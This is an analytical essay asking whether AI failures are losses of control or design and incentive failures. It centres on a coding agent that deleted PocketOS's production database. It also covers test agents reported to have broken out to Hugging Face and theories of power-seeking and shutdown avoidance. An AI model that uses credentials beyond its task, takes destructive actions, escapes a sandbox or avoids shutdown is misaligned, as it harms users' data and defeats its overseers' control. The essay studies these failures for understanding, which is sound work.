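# Are AI failures losses of control, or failures of design and incentives?

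## What the two descriptions say

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does harm or acts outside its instructions, people tend to describe the event in one of two ways. Some say that its makers or users lost control of it. Others say that it did what its training data, its objectives and its owners' incentives led it to do, and that the failure lies in how people built and deployed it. Most recent cases involve agents, which are language models run in a loop with software tools so that their outputs become actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Calling a system an agent doesn't imply that it has a mind. The dispute intensified in July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and tools. A much smaller case from April of that year is easier to analyze.

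### One deletion, two accounts

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's production database, which stored its customers' live data. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running on Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6.

*Gone in 9 seconds*, an article from the Australian Computer Society, recounts the incident as PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, told it. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It then used an access token (in effect a password for programs) that had nothing to do with the task to send Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, a command to delete a storage volume. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the volume was gone in nine seconds. It held both the production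 data and the latest backups. The newest backup Crane could then recover was three months old, so his customers lost every reservation made since.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS eventually got the data back, but advises caution about the story because part of it comes from the chatbot itself. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it produced what he called a written confession, with lines about having guessed instead of verifying. A language model generates such text as a plausible continuation of the conversation, so the confession is weak evidence of what caused the command. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that another coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

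In the loss-of-control description, the agent broke explicit safety rules that Crane had given it, "entirely on its own initiative" as he put it, and nobody could step in within nine seconds. The trade press took up this version in headlines such as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The press usually calls an agent "rogue" when it acts without authorisation, but the word suggests that the agent has a will of its own, which the facts do not establish. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives a similar account. Its entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision", although the summary is AI-generated and the OECD does not offer it as an official view.

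The design account focuses on the access that the agent's token gave it. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, a consultant's commentary, Brinsa (2026) points out that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded that access. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane also put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's "deranged" choice. One call to Railway could wipe a volume and its backups, and tokens with broad permissions let an agent reach from staging into production.

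There is also a commercial side to this. Crane blamed "an industry that markets AI safety faster than it ships it" in the subtitle of his post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. TechSpot notes that Railway had been promoting coding agents to its customers.

The two accounts agree on nearly all the facts but disagree about what PocketOS had authorised the agent to do. The agent exceeded its authority if PocketOS's instructions set the limits, but not if the limits were whatever it had access to. Access seems a poor test of authority, since finding the key to a cupboard doesn't entitle an employee to empty it. But it is a good guide to how much damage is possible. A written rule only makes a prohibited command less likely, whereas a token without permission to delete would have protected the data whatever text the model generated.

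### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control, in the plain sense of the phrase, means that an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot, or do not, promptly steer or stop it. The PocketOS deletion fits this definition. The definition does not require lasting damage or a system with aims of its own.

The best-known official definition, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is far stronger. The report is a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reserve "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". They discuss the unintended behaviour of present systems separately, under reliability. They also set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so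 many decisions that they gradually lose their authority. In February 2026, before the summer's intrusions, they judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's code for developers of general-purpose AI, sets a much lower bar for loss of control. It defines the term as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ...". The word "reliably" makes this definition broad, because a model that usually obeys but has disobeyed once is already hard to direct reliably.

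*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies both definitions to an earlier deletion much like the one at PocketOS, in which a coding system wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It concludes that the event fits the European definition but not the safety report's, because people regained control easily. The study used the report's 2025 edition, which required "no clear path to regaining control" and left it unclear whether an event would count as a loss of control if recovery was possible but ruinously expensive. The 2026 definition counts such a case, though the glossary still carries the old phrase.

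The European wording is a little narrower than it looks because it appears in a list of "systemic" risks, which must have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One small firm's lost bookings fit the wording of the definition but would hardly meet those conditions.

Other definitions fall between these two or beyond them:

- In IST's *Q&A* (2026), a newsletter of the Institute for Security and Technology, the term covers models that diverge from authorised constraints until a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the outcome. PocketOS arguably fits, if only for nine seconds.
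- *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the condition that there be no clear path back, but includes control that people cede passively as well as control that systems actively undermine.
- A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, is broad enough to take in a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators".

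*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the safety report's narrow definition because catastrophic cases need a more urgent response. Stix and colleagues instead divide loss of control into three grades. "Deviation" causes some harm and is easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they adapted from a US government risk assessment. The PocketOS case falls far below that line, so it counts as a deviation.

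Two people can say "we lost control" and mean events that differ in scale by many orders of magnitude. People can then easily pass off evidence for the smaller event as evidence for the larger one. An explainer in The Indian Express on the incidents of 2026 lists what a stronger claim would need: agents that pursue their own goals, resist attempts to stop them, or repeatedly break through controls meant to contain them. The PocketOS case shows none of these. Nobody tried to stop the agent while it ran, and the token it used was valid.

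### Design failure and incentive failure

Design failure is harm traceable to how people built or deployed a system, including its training data, objective, permissions, tests or safeguards. Railway's missing confirmation step is a clear example. The term does not imply carelessness, since a careful team can still make a design error.

An incentive failure is harm that can be traced to what someone rewarded. "Reward" has two unrelated meanings here. In training, it is a numerical score that software assigns to a model's output, while in business it is revenue, market share or investment. A coding agent might push past an obstacle because its training gave high scores to finished tasks, and a cloud provider might leave out a confirmation step because customers like speed. Both explanations are conjectures in the PocketOS case. Testing the first would require training records, and testing the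 second would require evidence of the provider's internal decisions.

### How developers train models and run them as agents

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, rather than writing rules for its behaviour. Training has two main stages.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Each wrong prediction slightly adjusts the weights, and over billions or trillions of examples the model picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and how people write about everything, including machines. The result is a base model with broad knowledge and no particular role.

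Developers then refine the model. One of their main methods is reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. The score may come from human preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Either way, the score is a stand-in for what the developers want, so a model can earn a high score in a way they did not intend, which is called reward hacking.

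Training can also produce the wrong behavior when the score is right. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot and ignored the coin. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system tends to do and what its developers or users intend. The term covers trivial cases like this one as well as dangerous ones, regardless of how the mismatch arose.

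A developer turns a model into an agent by surrounding it with software that passes it a task, carries out the commands in its output, and feeds the results back as new input until the task ends. The model may come from one company, the surrounding software from another, and the credentials from a third, as at PocketOS. Developers often train and test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the outside world, though whether it is depends on how they configured it.

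### Where to look for a cause

One can look for the cause of a failure like the one at PocketOS at several levels.

The most immediate cause is the model's action, since the agent issued a delete command when asking for help would have been enough. This is true but explains little, because it leaves open why the model was likely to produce that command.

An answer to that lies in the data and scores used to train the model, which outsiders can seldom see. Developers know what data they used and what safety problems came up during development, but Bengio and colleagues observe that they leave much of this undisclosed. Crane could see what the agent did on his systems but not how Anthropic had trained the model.

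Stix and colleagues concentrate on the safeguards around the model because these are much easier to inspect than its inner tendencies, which researchers understand poorly. Anyone can check where a system runs, what resources it can reach and what it may do with them. Their advice includes the old security principle of least privilege, which is to grant only the access that a task needs. At PocketOS, a token limited to staging would have been enough for the task.

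The safeguards depended on decisions by companies. Railway chose to let a single call delete a volume. PocketOS ran an agent that could reach a powerful token, and it had no recent backup elsewhere, though Crane says he did not know that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Anysphere and Anthropic decided what checks their products needed before sale.

Bengio and colleagues argue that firms that spend heavily on reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals, and that companies underinvest in safety when the harm falls on others. The car rental firms that lost their bookings, for example, had presumably not chosen the agent. Market pressure can explain why weak set-ups are common, but not why this one failed when it did, while other firms under the same pressure had no such loss.

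A failure can have causes at several levels at once. The deletion would not have happened if the model had stopped to ask, or if its access token had narrower permissions. Which of these people call "the" cause often depends on what they hope to change.

### Three questions in one dispute

Arguments over such cases tend to run three questions together: what happened, why it happened, and who must answer for it.

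In its plain sense, "loss of control" describes what happened without giving a cause, and logs, permissions and timings can settle whether it occurred. "Design failure" and "incentive failure" explain why something happened. Proving that a token granted too much access therefore doesn't show that the operators were in control, nor would proof that they lacked control show that the model caused the failure. Stronger definitions of loss of control blur this distinction when they include a cause, such as a system actively undermining oversight.

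The cause of an AI failure matters because different causes need different remedies. The Indian Express proposes better security for weak containment, and better alignment, which means making systems pursue what their developers intend, for badly specified objectives. The newspaper argues that the case for slowing development becomes much stronger only if systems begin to defeat serious attempts to control them.

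The cause of a failure does not by itself determine who is legally or morally responsible. According to the newspaper, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that companies should be responsible for harm their agents cause, even if the companies did not intend it. On that view, Crane's customers could have a claim whether the deletion began with a quirk of the model or with a badly scoped token, but that would not settle which of the four companies owes them compensation.

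## Stories of runaway creations and their use in talk about AI

People told stories in which something made by humans escapes or harms its maker long before anyone could build a machine that acts on its own. The most famous is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). A report that a company lost control of an AI agent, especially under a headline with the word "rogue" in it, resembles these stories, which most readers already know. A sceptic can fairly ask whether the description comes from the evidence or from the stories. Their plots differ, though. In some the creation turns on its maker, in others a servant carries out an order too literally, and in Shelley's novel much of the trouble starts when the maker abandons his creation.

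### Creations that turn on their makers

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers mass-produced for factories by a company called Rossum's Universal Robots destroy their creators. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) describes the robots as hard not to sympathise with, and traces the same plot through HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Skynet in *The Terminator* and the doll in *M3GAN*. The historian Amanda Foreman, in *Ancient Automatons, Modern Worries*, points to an earlier example, Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1893), in which a chess-playing automaton murders its master.

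Even in these stories, the machine's will is seldom the whole explanation. When the robots besiege the factory in *R.U.R.*, the managers argue about who is to blame. One of the company's scientists confesses that he secretly altered the robots' make-up, and its business manager protests that worldwide demand, not the management, determined how many robots they made. The play can be read as showing both a design failure and a failure of commercial incentives.

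James Whale's 1931 film, starring Boris Karloff as the creature, did much to establish the popular image of Frankenstein's monster. An assistant steals an abnormal brain for the body, which gives the creature's violence a source it doesn't have in Mary Shelley's novel. In *It's Promethean, Man!*, a study of the Frankenstein myth, Robert Terrill (2022) says he thinks far more people know the retellings than have read the novel. He notes that the creature in the retellings is sometimes a lone menace to its inventor and sometimes a vast army.

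The popularity of the rebellion plot is poor evidence that machines will rebel. World Literature Today attributes that popularity to the need for conflict in stories. Some films, such as *Interstellar*, show AI systems cooperating with people, but these films make less of an impression.

### Servants that obey too literally

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), an apprentice whose master has told him to fill a water butt remembers enough of a spell to make a broom carry the water. The broom obeys him rather than rebelling, but it continues after the butt is full because he has forgotten the words that stop it. He nearly drowns before his master returns. King Midas, in Greek myth, has a similar problem when he wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold and finds that this includes his food.

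In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that someone brings to life as a servant. In one tale, the rabbi's wife sends the golem to fetch water, and it floods the house because she has not told it when to stop. The best-known tale is about Rabbi Judah Löw of Prague, who forgot to shut his golem down. As The Wilson Quarterly's *Ignorance and Bliss* retells it, Löw animated the golem by putting a slip of paper with God's name in its mouth, and took the slip out every Friday evening so that the golem would rest on the Sabbath. One Friday he left it in, and the golem ran amok.

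Goethe's poem can support either side of the dispute. The apprentice gave the broom an order with no stopping point, which is a design failure, and then could not stop it, which most people would call losing control. Aberystwyth University cites the poem and the golem of Prague as dramatisations of the fear of losing control. The poem also offers a comforting remedy, since the apprentice, unlike Shelley's characters, has a master to call on. Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern "Monsters"?* points out that the master averts disaster by using the same magic more skilfully, much as some people expect better technology to repair the damage done by earlier technology.

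### The maker who walks away

Victor Frankenstein, a student grieving for his mother, assembles a body from parts of human and animal corpses and brings it to life. The sight fills him with "breathless horror and disgust", and he runs from the room. The creature, left to fend for himself, learns to speak by watching a family from hiding. People drive him off when they see him, and he eventually kills Victor's young brother.

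The creature then confronts Victor on a glacier in the Alps and makes him listen to the story of his abandonment. He says that "misery made me a fiend". The political scientist Eileen Hunt, interviewed in WBUR's *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?*, calls this confrontation the heart of the novel. The creature asks for a companion like himself, and Victor agrees despite the murder, because he thinks he owes the creature one.

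Victor breaks the promise when the companion is half made, because he imagines the pair breeding a new species that could destroy humanity. He tears her to pieces in front of the creature. Hunt compares his reasoning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiments about superintelligence, in which AI multiplies until people can no longer control it. She also holds that Victor's act of cruelty, however well meant, leads to the novel's final series of deaths, so in her reading the way he acts on his fear of losing control makes matters worse.

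The novel also allows the more familiar moral that Victor was too ambitious, which he draws himself when he warns his listener "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge". Readers have to decide how far to trust him, since excessive ambition is a more flattering fault than running away from his creature. Henry Greely, a law professor who writes about bioscience, takes the novel to be about duties of care, and a stage play based on it to be about a man who presumed to have divine powers. He thinks modern science should mainly heed the novel.

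### Asimov and Wiener

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov called the fear of humanlike machines the "Frankenstein complex". In a 1981 passage that Aberystwyth University quotes, he wrote that a machine becomes more frightening as human control over it decreases, and that people can feel this fear in advance by imagining a machine completely out of control.

Isaac Asimov's robots have built-in laws, the first of which forbids harming people, and when they go wrong the cause is usually in how those laws work together. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot keeps circling a pool of selenium. Its makers had strengthened the law that makes it protect itself, because it was expensive, and a man then gave it an order too casually. The law and the order cancel out at a certain distance from the pool, so the robot circles at that distance.

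The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, drew engineering advice from folklore. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), he grouped "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw" as tales in which magic carries out requests literally. In Jacobs's story, a couple wish on a talisman for £200. Their son is then killed by machinery at his factory, and the company pays them £200 in compensation while admitting no responsibility. Wiener also included the tale of the fisherman and the genie from the *Arabian Nights*, which fits less well because the genie has vowed to kill the man who frees him, so the danger comes from his intentions rather than a misunderstanding.

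Wiener then gave industrial and military versions of the tales. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Generals might train a machine on war games whose rules for victory do not match what their country wants, and it could then produce a policy that wins on points but sacrifices national survival. He concluded that people who use a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

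Wiener returned to the same tales in his book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He wrote that a goal-seeking machine will not necessarily seek its owners' goals unless they design it to do so, and that they have to foresee every step. This is an argument about design, and in it Wiener anticipated what AI developers now call reward hacking.

The literal servant is still an imperfect analogy for a language model. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke explicit written rules, whereas a servant as literal as Goethe's broom would have followed them. The tales also assume that the servant receives the order exactly as it was given, but the coin experiment showed that training does not guarantee this.

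Wiener also saw problems besides bad objectives. He began the 1960 article by rejecting the popular assumption that machines can produce only what people have put into them. Programs that learned to play checkers could already outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and he thought such programs escaped their makers' "completely effective control". He also worried that if a machine works faster than people can follow, they may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. The nine seconds at PocketOS fit that description fairly well.

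According to a 2015 commentary in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Wiener knew that technology can go wrong even in the hands of the most responsible engineers, because it interacts with its surroundings in ways that nobody can fully predict. He therefore had limited faith in fail-safe devices, which protect only against dangers that someone has already recognised. He said that he would hate to ride in an automatically steered car on its first trial without a handle for taking over.

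In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener also described the use of automation for personal profit or nuclear war as a form of sorcery. He used the term "gadget worshiper" for a type of manager who admires machines for their speed and accuracy but also, Wiener suspected, because they let him shift responsibility for dangerous decisions away from himself.

Later writers on AI risk recognised Wiener as a predecessor. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, notes a strong overlap between his 1960 article and the forum's own discussions, and quotes the passages on the war game and the apprentice. Stories about servants who obey too literally are therefore part of the history of AI-risk writing as much as they are part of the case for blaming design.

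### Winner, Latour and the duty of care

The political theorist Langdon Winner's book *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examines the idea that technology has escaped human control. Terrill quotes his description of the Frankenstein myth as "the closest thing we have to a definitive modern parable" about technological power. Winner took the novel's real subject to be the plight of things that people create without enough care, so he saw the sense that technology is out of control as partly a result of its makers' inattention.

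Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, made the same reading famous in his essay "Love Your Monsters" (2012). *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, from the essay's publisher, the Breakthrough Institute, sums up his argument that Victor's sin was taking fright and abandoning his creation, not wanting to create life. The New Atlantis quotes his lesson that "we must care for our technologies as we do our children". According to Scientific American, he thought that no technical advance would ever give people total control and that technology would always need tending.

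Clive Hamilton replied in *Love Your Scapegoats* by rewriting the plot. In his version the true creator is Victor's chemistry professor, who glories in the monster, while Victor is only an assistant and runs away. The satire makes a reasonable objection when applied to AI, since a company can be devoted to its product and still release it too early. A Scientific American article for the novel's bicentenary in 2018 raised a different problem, that caring for a monster requires some agreement about when it is misbehaving. The article also mentioned OpenAI, which was closer to what Latour had in mind, as it was then an initiative of Elon Musk's to develop safer AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eight years later.

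### What surveys can measure

There is little evidence on whether these stories shape what people believe about AI. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two Cambridge researchers, began by classifying the stories. From 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, they identified four hopes about intelligent machines and paired each with a fear. For instance, they paired the hope of power over others with the fear that the machines will turn on their owners.

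In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then put all eight ideas to the British public. A market research firm commissioned by the BBC surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel and weighted their answers to represent the UK population. The 15% who had not heard of AI, or were unsure, answered no further questions about it. The others read a one-sentence description of each idea and said whether they had come across it, how they felt about it and whether they expected it to come true.

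| Idea | Sentence in the survey, shortened | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | We over-rely on machines, which replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Ease | Computers do more tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
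| Alienation | We prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality | Medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | We become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Uprising worried 45% of respondents, a little fewer than obsolescence or alienation. The label "uprising" is stronger than the question behind it, because computers could become more powerful than people without rebelling. The 30% figure for uprising therefore does not measure how many Britons expect something like *R.U.R.* None of the eight sentences mentions a machine that follows an order too literally or a maker who neglects what he made, so the survey cannot be used to compare the influence of the different kinds of story.

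The direct evidence about fiction is even weaker. When the survey asked people to describe AI to a friend, 622 replied, and a quarter of them mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned fiction, six of them naming Steven Spielberg's film *AI: Artificial Intelligence* and two *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues consider this too few to draw any conclusion. They found that men were more likely than women to have heard of the uprising idea (48% against 39%), and suggest that this may be because science fiction was long aimed at adolescent boys. But they were surprised that poorer and less educated respondents were less likely to have heard of it, because British tabloids often illustrate AI news with pictures of the Terminator.

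A survey like this cannot show what caused the fears. Respondents said whether they had heard each idea "in the media or in conversation", so their answers don't distinguish hearing it from a scientist on the news from hearing it in a film. Frightening films might make people afraid of AI, or people who are already afraid might remember such films better. An experiment could test these explanations by showing a film to randomly chosen viewers and comparing their opinions with other people's some months later. Cave and colleagues called for interviews to trace where individuals got their ideas.

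Newer surveys measure how the public feels about AI but don't settle where those feelings come from. In a King's College London survey reported by Euronews (2026), the British public was more fearful than excited about AI, mainly because of jobs, and four in ten thought it had more disadvantages than advantages. In a poll for the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, 39% of adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* found that "scary" was among the words people commonly used about it. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of such research, is more cautious and describes sentiment as mixed, perhaps leaning towards concern. The worry about jobs matches what Cave and colleagues found in 2019, and people can have it without having seen *The Terminator*.

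Fiction could also affect the people who build the technology. World Literature Today argues that stories of AI disaster do more to make the future they depict seem exciting than to warn people against it, and gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg spending billions on a "metaverse", an idea Neal Stephenson invented for a bleak novel. Language models also learn from text that includes such stories, but whether this changes their behaviour is a separate question for experiments on training data.

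### Readings of del Toro's film

Guillermo del Toro's film of *Frankenstein* reached Netflix in November 2025 and prompted a round of essays about AI. In an interview that WBUR replayed, del Toro said he worried less about artificial intelligence than about "natural stupidity". He wanted Victor's arrogance to resemble that of the "tech bros", who make things without considering the consequences. Every's *Frankenstein Is Not Your AI Metaphor (At Least, Not Like That)* (2025) argues that the interesting part of the story begins after the creature opens his eyes, when the question becomes what Victor owes him.

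In The Star's *Fight AI's Frankenstein fate*, law professor Dov Greenbaum and biomedical informatics professor Mark Gerstein take the lesson of Shelley's *Frankenstein* to be "don't walk away from what you create". They therefore want AI companies to follow drug manufacturers' example by documenting their training data, testing systems before release and monitoring them afterwards. They expect that, without regulation, companies competing for users' attention will sacrifice accuracy for market share.

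In one of their examples, a court fined a California lawyer $10,000 because AI had fabricated 21 of the 23 case citations in a brief. This doesn't fit easily into a story about a neglectful maker, because the lawyer hadn't checked the citations either. The PocketOS deletion also differs from *Frankenstein*, which has one maker and no customers, because four companies had a part in it. "Abandonment" is an odd word for firms that keep updating and selling their models, although it may suit a company that releases a system and doesn't watch what happens next.

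Del Toro's film adds to Shelley's story a war profiteer named Harlander, who pays for Victor's experiments in the hope of becoming immortal. The critic Scott Collura, speaking to WBUR, compared Harlander to a venture capitalist. Shelley's Victor has no investor, so only the film offers a counterpart to the commercial pressures on an AI company.

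## The case for calling the failures loss of control

The argument that people could lose control of AI requires a system that is good at reaching a goal and people who happen to be in the way. A "goal" here means only the outcome the system's actions steer towards. The system doesn't have to hate people or be conscious, and most researchers who warn about losing control would agree that a resentful monster is a poor model for it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) retells an old illustration from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He imagined a machine whose task was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. The machine might turn the whole planet, including everyone on it, into computers, because more computing power makes a proof more likely.

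These researchers usually use "loss of control" in the strong sense, in which people lose control permanently, rather than in the plain sense that fits the PocketOS deletion. They connect the two by arguing that whatever leads an agent to bypass a small obstacle today would lead a far more capable agent to bypass its operators.

### Different goals, the same steps

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and improve themselves even if their goals were harmless. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The definition implies that designers need to counteract these drives, and Omohundro concluded that intelligent systems would need careful design to prevent harmful behaviour.

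Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) put the idea in the form most people now use. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, but people with very different aims file one because not filing causes trouble that would get in the way of most of those aims.

The first part of Bostrom's two-part argument is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A brilliant machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom is countering the hope that a sufficiently clever system would see that its goal was silly and drop it. His claim is about what is possible, and he says explicitly that it isn't about how easy it would be to give a machine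 any particular goal.

The second part is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to take the same intermediate steps, because those steps improve the chances of reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. A machine that counts sand and a machine that calculates the digits of pi have different goals, but both will get further if they keep running and nobody changes their goals. Bostrom thinks that for software, preserving its goals may be more basic than survival, since a program can copy itself and the fate of one copy need not matter. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that rewrites its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

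The same reasoning applies to much more modest goals. A missing credential hinders nearly any coding task, so an agent trained to be good at finishing such tasks will often look for another credential. The record doesn't establish that the agent at PocketOS planned the deletion this way, but the argument doesn't require the agent to have any goal beyond its assigned task.

### A fork with four endings

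Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun had suggested that fears of power-seeking machines come from imagining machines as people. Turner and colleagues responded with a mathematical model of an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing a move in every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

In a small example, an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to one end state, A, and the right branch lets the agent choose among three, B, C and D. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, so its long-run average reward is the reward of that state.

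If nobody knows the agent's goal, we can model the four rewards as independent draws from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Ties then have probability zero, and each end state has a 1/4 chance of having the highest reward. Going left is optimal only when A has the highest reward, so the optimal policy goes right with probability 3/4. If A represents being switched off, an optimal agent with a random goal avoids being switched off three times in four, even though none of the possible goals explicitly includes survival. With 99 end states on the right, it would do so 99 times in 100.

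The argument also works without a random draw, for any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states. A gets the highest reward in only 6 of them, so the agent goes right in the other 18. Whenever A is best, exchanging its reward with B's makes the right branch best, so every assignment that favours left can be matched with a different one that favours right. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for environments with the right kind of symmetry. They apply it to the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen and staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes open. For most ways of assigning rewards, an optimal player avoids the ghosts, even though most of those rewards look nothing like the game's real score.

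"Power" here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The agent at the fork seeks power in this sense when it turns right.

### From optimal policies to trained models

The theorem concerns optimal policies, and trained models are not optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even policies that outperform people are rarely optimal, although they expected their main conclusions to carry over. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Developers also try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random, though the paper warns that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage the wrong sort of power-seeking.

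Alexander Turner, its lead author, later extended the result to some decision procedures that fall short of optimal, and then came to doubt how people used it. In the essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and regrets the thousands of hours he spent on the theorems. He also objects to the word "reward", which in training is a number that controls how strongly the algorithm adjusts the network. The finished model doesn't necessarily seek that number.

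He also objects to arguments from counting, because the number of possible models with some property is a bad guide to what training will produce. He quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who point out that a network could memorise its training examples in vastly more ways than it could learn a rule that also works on new ones. If counting were a good guide, networks would almost never learn the rule, but in practice they regularly do.

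But Turner's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He denies that there is good evidence that pretraining followed by light reinforcement learning will produce a system that schemes against its makers. He leaves out systems that people deliberately train to act as agents, and when a commenter described long training of that kind, rewarded by outcomes, he agreed that it "could be a very bad idea". Training coding agents by scoring them on finished tasks is closer to the case he left out than to the one he disputes. He still worries about people handing large projects to agents.

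The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) tests the counting argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Adapted to the fork, his test replaces the single "off" state on the left with ten states, in each of which the agent does something harmless such as counting sheep. The best of the thirteen end states is now on the left ten times in thirteen, so by the same reasoning most agents would go left and stay there. If that is right, adding harmless states is an easy fix for the danger. If it is wrong because a capable agent would treat the ten states as much the same, then the number of states was never much of a guide to what the agent would do. Thorstad leans towards the second answer.

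The theorem seems to support the modest conclusion that an agent can avoid shutdown without anything like a survival instinct, so the charge of anthropomorphism fails against this version of the argument. The theorem does not establish how likely any actual model is to behave this way.

### Models that are grown

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rely less on theorems. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that companies grow modern AI rather than craft it. According to a summary by the critical site Mind Matters (2025), the book then argues that people lose control over what they grow, and that the resulting systems will develop their own goals and most likely kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

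Engineers understand gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors, and they can print out every weight. But they mostly cannot explain how the weights together produce a given behaviour. The book's companion site, If Anyone Builds It, gives the short answer "No" to whether experts understand what goes on inside AIs, and "Probably" to whether intelligence is understandable in principle. Some models write out intermediate reasoning in English, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to help less than people hope, since there are already signs that the written reasoning is not always faithful. IT Brief New Zealand, retelling the argument, notes that nobody can point to where a model's knowledge of physics is.

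In the PocketOS case, an engineer at Railway could find the command that deleted a volume without asking for confirmation, and add the missing step. Claude's weights contain no similar line that an engineer could find and fix to stop the agent from using a token unrelated to its task. Anthropic could train the model further until it stopped doing such things in tests, but that would shift its tendencies without removing a faulty part, and only more tests could show whether it had worked. "Design failure" suggests a mistake in a design, which is true of Railway's system but a stretch for the model.

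This premise is the best supported part of the book's case. Even Thorstad, who rejects the larger conclusion, thinks current models remain difficult to interpret despite recent advances. The inference from growing a model to losing control of it is much weaker. Farmers grow wheat and have a good idea of what will come up. Developers choose the training data, the scores and the agent's permissions, and they can inspect all of those. They lose the ability to check a model by reading it, which is far less than losing the ability to stop it.

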